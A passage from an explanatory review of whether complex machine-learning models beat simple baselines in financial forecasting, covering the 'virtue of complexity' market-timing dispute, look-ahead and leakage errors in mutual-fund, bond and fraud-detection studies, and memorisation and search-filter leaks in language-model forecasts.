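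Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the downloaded model on financial data, made the portfolios worse, with a Sharpe ratio of at most 0.07. Training the same kind of model from scratch on financial data raised the ratio to 5.42, far above the downloaded version but still below CatBoost's 6.39. One version of TimesFM, which Rahimikia and colleagues trained on worldwide returns and company characteristics, did beat CatBoost, with a ratio of 7.62. The comparison was not quite even, because that CatBoost model was trained only on US data. However, more data did not reliably help the conventional models and sometimes weakened their portfolios.

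Rahimikia and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not consistently outperform strong benchmarks. Their portfolio results also depend on trading costs, since daily rebalancing is expensive. At a cost of 0.20%, some of the portfolios still had a positive Sharpe ratio, but at 0.40% every portfolio in their cost tables earned less than the risk-free rate.

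## A disputed case: market timing with thousands of parameters

Most of the comparisons so far left out a well-known simple rule, but sometimes nobody knows which simple rule a complex model resembles until someone analyzes the model. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) fitted a regression with 12,000 coefficients to 12 months of US stock market returns and reported that it could time the market. Kelly, who also co-wrote the study of 30,000 US shares with Gu and Xiu, works at Yale and at the investment firm AQR. *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reported that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025.

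### Fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 months

Kelly and colleagues started with 15 monthly variables: the previous month's market return and 14 of the predictors that Welch and Goyal had tested. To make a pair of new predictors, they multiplied each variable by a random number, added up the results, and took the sine and the cosine of the sum. Doing this 6,000 times with fresh random numbers gave 12,000 predictors, called random Fourier features. The random numbers then stay fixed, so the regression has to estimate only one coefficient $\beta_i$ for each feature $S_i$:

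$$R_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\beta_i S_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

An ordinary regression has no unique solution when the number of features $P$ exceeds the number of months $T$. Twelve months give 12 equations, and infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients satisfy them all exactly. Ridge regression chooses one set by adding a penalty $z$ on the squared coefficients. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (R_{t+1}-S_t'\beta)^2+z\sum_i\beta_i^2,$$

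and the solution is

$$\hat\beta(z)=\Big(zI+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_tS_t'\Big)^{-1}\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_tR_{t+1}.$$

The term $zI$ guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. As $z$ approaches zero, the solution approaches the perfect fit to the training data that has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Researchers call this limit ridgeless regression.

A huge regression of this kind need not produce wild forecasts. Suppose there is one month of training data, with a return of 2%, and every feature equals 1 in that month. The smallest coefficients that fit the return exactly are 0.5% each with four features and 0.02% each with 100 features. If each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the next month, the forecasts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1% in the small model and 0.2% in the large one. Forecast errors peak when a model has about as many features as months of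 training data, because then only one set of coefficients fits and it may contain enormous values. Errors fall again as more features are added, a pattern called double descent.

Small coefficients explain only why a large model does little harm. Kelly and colleagues expect it to help because nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, and more features can approximate it more closely. They proved that, under their assumptions, the Sharpe ratio of a timing strategy rises with the number of features if the model leaves out some of the relevant ones. If the model contains all of them, the Sharpe ratio falls as complexity rises, as 양 (2025) notes in *Virtue of Complexity*, lecture slides from Seoul National University. Kelly (2025) bases practical advice on this theory in *The Virtue of Complexity*: "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

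In the empirical test, Kelly and colleagues refitted the regression every month on the previous 12 months and held an amount of the market proportional to the forecast. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features, reaching about 0.4. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the market's own ratio was 0.51 between 1931 and 2020, so the timing strategy did worse than holding the market.

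The reported gain is instead the strategy's alpha, the part of its return that a constant holding of the market cannot explain. The alpha was 2.9 standard errors above zero (a t-statistic of 2.9). The information ratio, which is the alpha divided by the volatility of the unexplained return, was about 0.3. Combining the strategy with the market in the best proportions would have given a Sharpe ratio of $\sqrt{0.51^2+0.3^2}$, or 0.59.

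Kelly and colleagues did compare their strategy with a simple rule, time-series momentum, which sets the holding according to the market's average return over the past 12 months divided by its standard deviation. They found that this rule didn't explain their strategy's alpha.

### The forecast as an average of past returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, rewrote the ridgeless forecast to see what it does with the training data. Let $r$ be the list of $T$ training returns, $Z$ the table of features that preceded them, with one row for each month, and $z_t$ today's features. When $P$ is larger than $T$, the ridgeless coefficients are $Z'(ZZ')^{-1}r$, so the forecast is

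$$\hat r_{t+1}=w_t'r,\qquad w_t'=z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}.$$

The forecast is therefore a weighted average of the 12 training returns, although the weights need not add up to one. A return gets a large weight if the features that preceded it resemble today's. The weights don't depend on the returns themselves, but this is also true of an ordinary regression and isn't a fault in itself. With a century of training data, the forecast would average the returns that followed past months with conditions like today's. But with 12 months of data and slow-moving predictors, the month most like today is usually the most recent one.

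The 12,000 features also drop out of the calculation. When $P$ is large, the product of two months' features is close to a fixed function of the 15 original variables $x$,

$$k(x_t,x_s)=\exp\left(-2\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert^2\right),$$

which equals 1 when the variables are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This function is called a Gaussian kernel.

Suppose the training data are the returns for January to March, and the task is to forecast April. Let the similarity $k$ be 0.4 for predictors one month apart, 0.3 for two months and 0.2 for three. The formula then gives these weights:

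| Training return | Similarity of its predictors to today's | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| March: +2% | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| February: −1% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| January: +3% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The weights fall faster than the similarities because the predictors behind February's return also resemble those behind March's, and the formula corrects for the overlap. The forecast for April is about +0.6%. If the three returns had been +3%, −3% and +3%, the regression would apply the same weights and again forecast about +0.6%, whereas a forecaster who noticed the alternation would expect a fall in April.

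If the predictors become more volatile, so that each month is half as similar to the others, the weights drop to 0.17, 0.11 and 0.05, and the forecast based on the returns in the table drops to 0.4%. The strategy therefore holds less of the market in volatile periods, whether or not returns have been lower in such periods.

Nagel concluded that the regression mechanically produces a momentum strategy that shrinks its positions when the predictors are volatile. That strategy can be written without any regression:

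$$\hat r_{t+1}=0.05\times\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\times\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the training window. Before this adjustment, the latest return has a weight of 15% and the oldest about 1%. The factor of 0.05 only sets the typical size of the position.

### Nagel's tests

Kelly and colleagues had divided returns by their recent volatility, so Nagel first reran the original strategy without that step. The division can create predictability, because dividing a constant expected return by a changing volatility produces a changing quantity that a model can forecast. Removing this small bias lowered the t-statistic of the alpha from 2.8 to 2.4. The simple momentum rule had a t-statistic of 3.7 and an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the strategy with 12,000 features.

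After Nagel accounted for the returns of both the market and the simple momentum rule, about a third of the complex strategy's alpha remained, with a t-statistic of 0.9. The kernel formula, applied directly to the 15 variables, left no alpha, so the thousands of features were an indirect way of calculating similarities between months.

The regression could still have learned the matching rule from the data. To test this, Nagel altered the market returns by adding random movements that tended to reverse over the next two months, so that momentum would lose money. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum. The regression kept following it, and its alpha became negative, with a t-statistic of −1.8. This is just short of the usual threshold for significance, but a regression that had merely failed to find the reversals should have had an alpha near zero.

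The theory of Kelly and colleagues also makes their result hard to explain as learning. Twelve months of data can reveal at most 12 combinations of the 12,000 coefficients. Using assumptions close to theirs, Nagel calculated that the best achievable Sharpe ratio would be 0.017 a year, or 0.10 if returns contained no noise. His calculation treats the features as independent and equally important. The real features all come from 15 variables and overlap heavily, so the calculation probably overstates how much the model has to learn. But even with only 1,200 features, the formula gives the reported 0.3 only if returns contain no noise.

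Kelly and colleagues had also observed that the strategy cut its holdings before recessions, and wrote that it "learns to divest leading up to recessions". Nagel argues that this happens because the predictors tend to vary less outside recessions, so the formula gives past returns larger weights in those periods.

### The authors' reply

Nagel had circulated a first version of his critique in June 2025. Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied to this and other criticism in July, in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, and argued that the challenges had little bearing on their theory or empirical findings.

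They first offered a placebo test, replacing the 15 predictors with artificial series that moved just as slowly but had nothing to do with returns. If slow-moving predictors were enough to produce the result, the artificial ones should have worked too, but the forecasting power disappeared. Nagel answered in August that the placebo series had constant volatility, so the test had also removed the volatility timing.

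Nagel's version of the test kept each predictor's real monthly shocks but randomly flipped their signs. This preserved the calm and turbulent periods while destroying most of the information in the direction of each change. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23. Together, the two tests show that the timing of volatility in the predictors matters for the result, while the direction in which dividends or interest rates moved matters very little. Nagel acknowledges that volatility might itself predict returns, so sign-flipping doesn't rule out every kind of information. But it does rule out the natural reading of the original paper, that the regression found complicated relationships between economic conditions and returns.

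Kelly and Malamud also objected to the test with reversals. As 양 summarises their reply, changing only the returns breaks the link between predictors and returns, so the model's failure to find one is unsurprising. This would explain a lack of profit better than a loss. The predictors also included the previous month's market return, so the model did have some information about reversals.

Their best argument concerns the baseline. They call Nagel's rule a distillation because Nagel built it by studying what the complex model does. It was not an established strategy that the model failed to beat, since nobody in 1930, or in 2020, was using the variance of these 15 predictors to scale a momentum strategy. If a complex model leads researchers to a profitable rule that they would not otherwise have found, it has been useful, even if the rule is simple.

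The argument is a good reply to anyone who says that Kelly and colleagues should have included this rule as a baseline, but it is a weaker defence of complexity. In Ruf and Wang's study of option hedging, a simple correction could also replace a network, but the network had learned that correction from the data. The market-timing regression would have produced its momentum rule from almost any returns. Nagel calls the rule's success a coincidence, and almost all of the gains came before the 1970s. Nagel's rule also looks good mainly in the older data, which counts against relying on it.

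### The missing intercept

Other critics focused on a smaller choice by Kelly and colleagues, who left the intercept out of their regression. The intercept is the constant that would let the model forecast the average return when the features contain no information. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving it out by arguing that it would pull the model towards the well-known momentum effect, and that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regression used returns divided by their volatility, and that these scaled returns averaged 0.16, about five standard errors above zero.

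With an intercept, the heavily penalised forecast approaches the average of the last 12 months' returns, a short-window version of the historical mean. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found a correlation of 97.5% between the two. Guo and colleagues showed that shrinking to this average is the best possible outcome if the features are worthless, because the ideal penalty is then infinite.

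They also pointed out that double descent occurs without any predictability. An error that falls as the model grows therefore doesn't show that the model is learning. In a standard theoretical case with worthless features, the extra squared error of ridgeless regression is the noise variance divided by $P/T-1$, so it falls from 11% of the noise variance with ten features per month to 0.1% with a thousand.

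The table gives Guo and colleagues' t-statistics for the alpha of the ridgeless strategy with 12,000 features. The right-hand column also controls for a strategy that uses the 12-month average as its forecast.

| Version of the regression | Alpha against the market | Alpha against the market and the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|
| With intercept, 1931–2020 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| With intercept, 1975–2020 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
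| Original, no intercept, 1931–2020 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| No intercept, features centred on zero, 1931–2020 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

The last row suggests that the original regression reconstructed part of the missing intercept from features whose averages were not zero. When Guo and colleagues subtracted those averages, most of the performance disappeared. To test the version with an intercept, they gave the model features from randomly chosen 12-month periods, which could not contain relevant information about the returns. The average Sharpe ratio over 100 trials was 0.43, the same as with the real features. In these runs, they chose the penalty using the training data.

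Guo and colleagues argue that their baseline addresses the complaint about distillation, since forecasters used average returns long before 2024. This holds for the regression with an intercept, but the case is weaker for the original regression. That strategy's returns had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month average, and the remaining t-statistic of 1.88 is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Nagel's rule explains more of the original result, but nobody had proposed it beforehand.

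Because the features are random, Kelly and colleagues repeated the exercise 1,000 times and averaged the performance figures. In 2025, Daniel Buncic of Stockholm University found that the advantage of larger models disappeared when he averaged the forecasts first, as an investor would, and added an intercept. Kelly and Malamud responded that averaging many small models creates an ensemble that is effectively a complex model. They added that the small models may have high Sharpe ratios but have much lower information ratios. The point about ensembles is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a good result from small models then also counts in favour of complexity.

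### Other markets and longer training windows

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also reported Sharpe ratios that rise with model complexity for international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2025), an independent Federal Reserve working paper on exchange rates, compared the method with linear regression and the persistence forecast and found "only modest, localized gains". A revision covering eight currency pairs (Kılıç, 2026) found that the method substantially outperformed ordinary linear regression when the training window was short, but linear regression is easy to beat in short windows because its estimation error is large.

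The case for complexity is stronger when the model learns from thousands of shares over decades. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) fitted a model with 360,000 factors (portfolios built from random features of each company's characteristics) to 360 months of data. Its pricing errors, the average returns a model leaves unexplained, were 54.8% smaller than those of a standard six-factor model. Nagel accepts that such a model is probably finding real patterns, because its Sharpe ratio is much higher with 360 months of training than with 12. In the market-timing study, 12 months worked better than longer windows, whereas a model that learns from data should improve with more of it.

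Even with longer windows, it may be better to select from many candidate factors than to use them all. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compared the ridgeless method, which gives every factor some weight, with basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. With 180 months of data, basis pursuit overtook the ridgeless method only far beyond 1,000 candidate factors per month, the limit of the earlier work. At 2.4 million per month, basis pursuit had a higher Sharpe ratio and a lower pricing error.

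## Future information in the training or test data

Even with a strong baseline, a comparison is unreliable if the model's data include information that nobody had when the forecast was due. Data leakage is the use of such information in training or testing a model, and look-ahead bias is one form of it. The problem goes well beyond finance. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined forecasts of civil war in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no event, by a wide margin. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did little or no better than decades-old regressions.

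### How the future gets in

The crudest leak comes from splitting a time series at random, as researchers routinely do with photographs. Suppose again that an index makes unpredictable moves of 50 points a day. If a random 80% of days go into the training data, about 64% of the test days have both neighbouring days in the training data. A model that predicts each of these days as the midpoint of its neighbours has an RMSE of $50/\sqrt{2}$, or about 35 points, compared with 50 for the persistence forecast. Its error is 29% lower than that of a strong baseline, even though the index's moves are unpredictable.

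A linear regression on the date cannot do this, because it can only fit a trend. A random forest or a neural network can, if its inputs include the date or a few slow-moving variables that together identify the date.

Cross-validation can cause a similar problem. This method divides the data into blocks and tests the model on each block in turn after training it on all the others, so a model trained partly on the 2010s may "forecast" the 1990s. In *Machine learning and fund characteristics help to select mutual funds*, DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023) point out that a study of fund managers by Kaniel and co-authors made its forecasts this way, while their own study used only past data.

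Overlapping returns can leak future information into the training data even when the training data come before the test data. Suppose a researcher forecasts, every month, the return over the next 12 months. The return for 2010 and the return from February 2010 to January 2011 share 11 months, so if monthly returns are independent, their correlation is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the training data stop in December 2009, their last target is the return for 2010, which an investor could not have known at the end of December 2009. The last example the investor could have used then is the one from December 2008, whose target is the return for 2009.

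Preparing the inputs can also leak future information. Neural networks train best when their inputs are of similar size, so researchers often divide each price by the highest price in the data. If that maximum comes from the whole sample, an index at 4,500 that later peaks at 6,000 enters the training data as 0.75, which indicates how far the index has left to rise. Scaling with the training data alone, as Sitaula and Opitz did, avoids this.

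Economic statistics change after publication. The first official estimate was that the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but later revisions put the fall at more than 8%. A researcher who matches today's figures with share prices from early 2009 is training the model on a much deeper recession than the figures available to investors showed at the time.

The choice of companies can also carry information from the future. If a sample contains only companies that still exist, every share that once fell by 80% belongs to a company that survived, so a fitted model can learn to buy after a crash. Testing a strategy on the past prices of an index's current members is a related error. Companies join an index because they have grown, so holding today's members would have beaten the index over the previous decade. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008) examined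 this bias over periods from 1926 to 2007 in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*.

Some outcomes become known only years later. A bank that makes three-year loans in 2015 has to wait until 2018 to learn which borrowers defaulted. If a researcher trains a model on those outcomes and tests it on applications from 2016, the loans come before the applications, but the model has learned from defaults that had not yet happened in 2016.

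### Switching one leak on at a time

A paper with a leak rarely shows how much the leak contributed, because its authors did not know it was there. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a leak's contribution by running the same backtest twice with one rule changed. In the clean version, the model used prices and trading volumes up to the close of one day, and the portfolio bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts at the next morning's opening price. The data covered 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones from 2010 to 2024, with a separate test for each year from 2016.

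They tested five leaks. In the first, the rolling statistics used as inputs included data from the three days after the decision date. In the second, the model used the whole day's high, low, close and volume, but the trade was made at that morning's opening price. The third scaled the inputs with statistics from the whole sample. In the fourth, the trade was made at the same closing price that the model had used as an input. The fifth measured which shares move together over a window that extended about half a year into the future.

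The table shows annual Sharpe ratios for US shares, after a trading cost of 0.05%, when the models were trained to forecast five-day returns. The momentum rule ranks shares by their past 20-day return and has no fitted parameters. LightGBM is a form of boosted trees.

| Model | No leak | Gain: inputs three days ahead | Gain: buying at the same day's open | Gain: whole-sample scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
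| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 |

The three-day look-ahead did not help the momentum rule, because its ranking does not use the rolling statistics that the leak altered. Such leaks often do not affect simple baselines, which use few of the prepared inputs. Ridge regression's lead over momentum grew from 0.19 in the clean backtest to 19.6 with the leak. Buying at the same day's open helped every model, including momentum, because a share that rises during the day moves up the ranking and the backtest buys it at a price from before the rise.

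The remaining leaks barely mattered. On average across the four more complex models, whole-sample scaling added 0.09 to the Sharpe ratio in the US and nothing in China, and buying at the same day's close added 0.07 in the US and 0.06 in China. A trader could not buy at a price that is still forming, but the portfolio's returns all come after the information it uses, so the error does little harm at these horizons. These leaks are still mistakes, and scaling could do more damage to a forecast of price levels, but an auditor should look first at whether an input overlaps with the return it is meant to forecast.

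The table only partly supports researchers' common assumption that flexible models exploit a leak more than simple ones do. Ridge regression, a linear method, gained about as much as boosted trees, and the two sequence networks gained far less. In this benchmark, individual inputs contain the future returns, and a few coefficients are enough to extract them. Flexibility should matter more when the leaked information is spread across many inputs, as when several slow-moving variables together identify the date.

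Zhang and colleagues did not reconstruct which companies belonged to each index on each date, so even their Sharpe ratios without the leaks may be too high. This affects the measured gains from the leaks less, because the runs with and without each leak used the same companies. They also tested each leak at full strength. Smaller leaks are harder to notice than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 20, because their results are believable.

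### One index in a mutual-fund study

A study by DeMiguel and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics* had a leak worth between one and two percentage points a year. They wanted to find US share funds that would beat the market after fees, and used data on 8,767 classes of fund shares from 1980 to 2020. The data described each class by 17 characteristics, such as size, fees, past alpha and how closely the fund followed the market. They trained the models on the first ten years, bought the tenth of funds with the highest forecast alpha and held them for 12 months. They then added a year of training data and repeated the process.

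DeMiguel and colleagues used sensible baselines. The two tree-based methods, gradient boosting and random forests, earned annual alphas of 2.36% and 2.69% after costs. An ordinary regression earned 1.21% and the elastic net 1.09%, neither significantly different from zero. Holding every fund in equal amounts earned −0.22%. The researchers concluded that investors could benefit from active funds, but only with sophisticated prediction methods.

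In 2025 Fausch, Frigg and colleagues found an error in the published code, and described it in *Does Machine Learning Really Help to Select Mutual Funds with Positive Alpha?* When a portfolio holds several funds for a year, those that do well come to make up a larger share of it. If $w_{i,r}$ is the weight of fund $i$ in month $r$ and $R_{i,r}$ is its return, the next month's weight should be proportional to

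$$w_{i,r}\,(1+R_{i,r}).$$

The code used $R_{i,r+1}$ instead. Each month's weights therefore depended on that month's own returns, which an investor would learn only at the end of the month.

Suppose a portfolio holds two funds in equal amounts, and next month one returns +5% and the other −5%. The portfolio should return zero, but the faulty code weights the first fund at 52.5% and the second at 47.5%, for a return of +0.25%. In general, the error raises the portfolio's monthly return by roughly the variance of that month's returns across its funds. If those returns have a standard deviation of 3.5%, the error adds 0.12 percentage points a month, or about 1.3 over the 11 monthly updates in a year.

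The leak was in the test. The models never received future data, so it did not affect which funds they chose. According to the notice that Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026) have attached to their replication files, the leak also affected the code for the simple portfolios, so the comparison was not rigged against the baselines. But the error helps a portfolio most when its funds differ most from one another. The tree-based methods may have gained so much from it because they found a strong link between activeness and performance among the most active funds.

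An article by IFA, an American adviser that recommends index funds and so has an interest in the outcome, gives the corrected figures. Alpha fell by 1.37 percentage points for gradient boosting, to about 1.0% a year, and by 1.42 points for random forests, to about 1.3%. The t-statistics are 1.14 and 1.29, too low to rule out luck. Fausch and colleagues also found survivorship bias, which they considered less important.

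They then repeated the study with data up to 2024. Firstlinks' *AI can’t pick winning funds, but it can help you avoid losers* (2026), by the investment writer Larry Swedroe, reports that no method, linear or not, picked a top tenth of funds with a significantly positive alpha. The methods were good at finding bad funds, and the lowest-ranked tenth lost about 2% to 3% a year. A long-short portfolio still had a significant alpha of 3.00% with random forests and 3.05% with gradient boosting. The elastic net did slightly better, at 3.58%. The more complex methods had an advantage only when the researchers forecast 36 months ahead.

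Almost all of the long-short alpha came from the funds sold short, and investors can't easily sell a mutual fund short. DeMiguel and colleagues gave this as their reason for concentrating on portfolios that only buy in the original paper. The remaining result is useful for deciding which funds to avoid, but a linear model is enough for that.

Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues accept that the original result disappears when the error is corrected. In a corrigendum of June 2026 they report that they can restore it with three changes: training on quarterly instead of annual data, choosing the models' settings by Bayesian optimisation (an automatic search in which earlier trials guide later ones), and updating the portfolio every quarter. Each change is reasonable. For example, more observations should reduce estimation error. But they adopted the changes after the original design had failed, and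 the returns from 1991 to 2020 are no longer out-of-sample for researchers who have already studied them. It would help to know how many other combinations they tried.

IFA knew of no independent replication of the new design, so the nearest evidence comes from other studies. In TUM School of Management's interview *Can AI Help Identify the Mutual Funds That Will Outperform?* (2026), Florian Weigert described a project that applied machine learning to more than 12,500 funds worldwide. Its models were also much better at identifying losers than at finding funds that would outperform. Mueller, Pugachyov and Weigert had a more favourable result without machine learning. They combined 19 established predictors into one score and report that the highest-scoring funds significantly outperformed both the average active fund and the average passive one. This suggests that if investors can pick good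 funds in advance, they may not need a complex model to do so.

### Bond returns

A finding can survive the correction of a leak. In *Bond Risk Premiums with Machine Learning* (2021), Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni reported strong evidence that trees and neural networks could forecast the excess returns of US government bonds. Some of the forecasts used information that was not yet available when they would have been made. The three published a corrigendum with Hoogteijling the same year, in which out-of-sample predictability was lower but the neural networks' forecasts remained statistically and economically significant. When a leak shows that a reported gain is too large, researchers still have to rerun the analysis to find out whether any of it was real.

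### Fraud labels from the future

The third corrected paper involves labels that arrive late. In 2020, Bao, Ke and colleagues published a model in the *Journal of Accounting Research* for detecting accounting fraud. They counted a company's annual report as fraudulent if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later took enforcement action over it. The boosting model discards most of the honest reports during training, so that the rare frauds carry more weight. It used 28 raw items from each company's accounts, such as total assets and inventories. The baseline was a logistic regression on seven variables from earlier research, most of them financial ratios. The test covered 2003 to 2008.

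Accounting fraud often lasts several years, so the same case can fall in both the training and the test data. Bao and colleagues wrote that the flexible model might be "better able to fit a fraudulent firm than a fraudulent firm-year". A company's raw accounts, such as its assets and share count, resemble last year's, so a model that learns to recognise the company from its 2001 accounts can flag it in 2003 without detecting anything suspicious. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues relabelled the training years of any such case as honest. That also matches what an analyst would have known in 2003, before the SEC had accused the company.

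Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the safeguard had missed some cases. Of the 413 fraud cases, 17 had two identification numbers. The SEC's case against the car-parts maker Delphi covered the years 2000 to 2004, but the dataset treated it as two separate frauds, one in the training data and one in the test data. The code did not match the two, so it left the early years labelled as fraud even though the SEC did not act on Delphi until 2006. The 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 fraudulent reports that the model had correctly flagged.

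Bao and colleagues published an erratum in September 2022. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, compares the old and new figures. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent report above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. NDCG covers only the 1% of reports that the model ranks as most suspicious and gives more credit for frauds nearer the top. The logistic regression values for both measures are calculated from the percentages that Gow quotes.

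| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, boosting model | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| NDCG, logistic regression | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| AUC, boosting model | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Frauds found in the top 1%, boosting model | 16 | 10 |
| Frauds found in the top 1%, logistic regression | 9 | 8 |

Without the leak, machine learning's 75% lead on NDCG became a 13% deficit, while its lead on AUC hardly changed, moving from 7.9% to 7.7%. The two measures differ so much because the leak helped with only a few companies. If it moves one company from the top 5% of the ranking to the top 0.5%, the company overtakes only another 4.5% of the honest reports. This makes almost no difference to AUC, which averages over all the frauds. But the company also enters the top 1%, where NDCG counts it.

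The table is also the clearest evidence in these cases that a flexible model can gain more from a leak than a simple one. The same mislabelled cases roughly doubled the boosting model's NDCG but raised the logistic regression's by only about 3%. The logistic regression has few parameters, and its inputs are mainly ratios, which give fewer clues to a company's identity.

Even the corrected test may be too generous. It leaves a two-year gap between training and test data because frauds typically come to light after about two years. But Gow points out that an early version of the paper put the average delay before the SEC's announcement at five years, so the training data for the 2003 test could still contain frauds that the SEC had not yet announced.

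The authors' explanation changed. When Walker asked about the double numbers, Ke replied that they distinguished frauds whose years were not consecutive in the sample. The gaps came from missing accounting items. The group defended the approach in a reply published in March 2021. In the erratum, they instead called it a coding error that had left about 10% of the overlapping cases uncorrected, and stressed that the boosting model still led on NDCG from 2003 to 2005. Gow objected that the original paper's main results covered 2003 to 2008, and doubted that the double numbering was an accident, since the authors had first defended it as a choice. Gow recommended that the journal retract the paper and publish a corrected version.

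Walker asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (Klein, 2023) describes the unpublished report that the journal sent Walker in June 2023. Two reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established, the senior editors agreed, and the journal closed the case. Klein does not allege misconduct but complains that the report never examined how 17 cases came to have two numbers. Klein edits *Econ Journal Watch*, which published Walker's critiques, and so is not neutral.

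### Language models and remembered markets

Researchers now also ask large language models to forecast returns from news headlines or to run simulated portfolios. Splitting the data by date does not keep future information out of these tests if the test period falls before the model's training cutoff, because the training text includes what happened next. For example, a model with a 2024 cutoff that is given headlines from February 2020 has already been trained on articles about the crash of March 2020. Pretrained time-series models carry the same risk if their training data included prices from the test period.

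In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked language models for past values of economic and financial series. The models could state exact values from before their training cutoff, but not from after it. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not stop it from using what it had memorised. Removing names and dates from the text didn't work reliably either, because the models could work out the company and the period from small clues. A correct "forecast" for a period before the cutoff could therefore come from either skill or memory, and more data from the same period cannot show which.

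In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Gao, Jiang and Yan propose a way to detect the problem. They estimate how likely a text is to have been in a language model's training data, then check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate for texts that probably were. If they are, at least some of the accuracy comes from memory. Researchers can use this method to check a forecast without waiting for new data.

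A language model's memory of its training data does not always improve a backtest. Glasserman and Lin (2024) had a language model judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company, backtested trades based on its answers, and repeated the test with the company's name removed. If the model had been recalling later returns, removing the names should have made the results worse. Within the training period the results improved, especially for large companies, apparently because what the model had learned about a well-known company interfered with its reading of the headline, and this lowered returns more than memory raised them.

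Agents that make trading decisions on their own seem more exposed. Li, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Profit Mirage* (2025) that the high backtested returns of such systems mostly disappeared after the underlying model's training data ended. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the periods after a cutoff are short. Over six months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would earn less than the risk-free rate about one time in four. One poor half-year after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of a leak. The evidence is stronger when many systems fail after their own models' cutoffs.

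### Search results that give away the answer

Many forecasting systems also search the web. To test one on past events, researchers usually set the search service to return only pages published before the forecast date. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (November 2026) tested whether such filters work. They took 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as a probability. Starting on 14 September 2026, they recorded every two days what four search services returned for each question. These records cannot contain the outcome, because it had not happened yet.

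After the questions were settled, the researchers chose 60 and repeated the original searches with each service's date filter on. A language model judged whether the search results revealed the outcome, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from those results. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

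| Search results | Questions where the results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded live (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date filter afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date filter afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date filter afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The fourth service, Parallel, could only filter for pages published after a date, so it had no equivalent test. The 10% for live results is mostly false alarms and outcomes that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold early.

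The filters fail because a page's date is a poor guide to when its content was written. A website may replace a preview of a match with the final score and keep the old date. Exa removed results dated after the forecast but kept those without a date, which were 61% of its results. Serper still returned some pages dated after the forecast, and Tavily attached no dates, so nobody could check its filter. Even a perfect archive of old pages could leak future information, because a search engine ranks the pages today, when it is clear which ones turned out to matter.

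Sports contracts made up more than half of the recorded evidence, so the leak may be larger or smaller for financial news, although earnings releases were among the pages that revealed outcomes. The leak had a large effect on the comparison with a baseline. When Tao and colleagues tested four language models on the live records, all four did worse than the market price, with Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 against the market's 0.176. A researcher relying on Exa's date filter would have seen a score of 0.080 and could have reported that a language model forecasts far better than the market.

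## Reporting the best of many attempts

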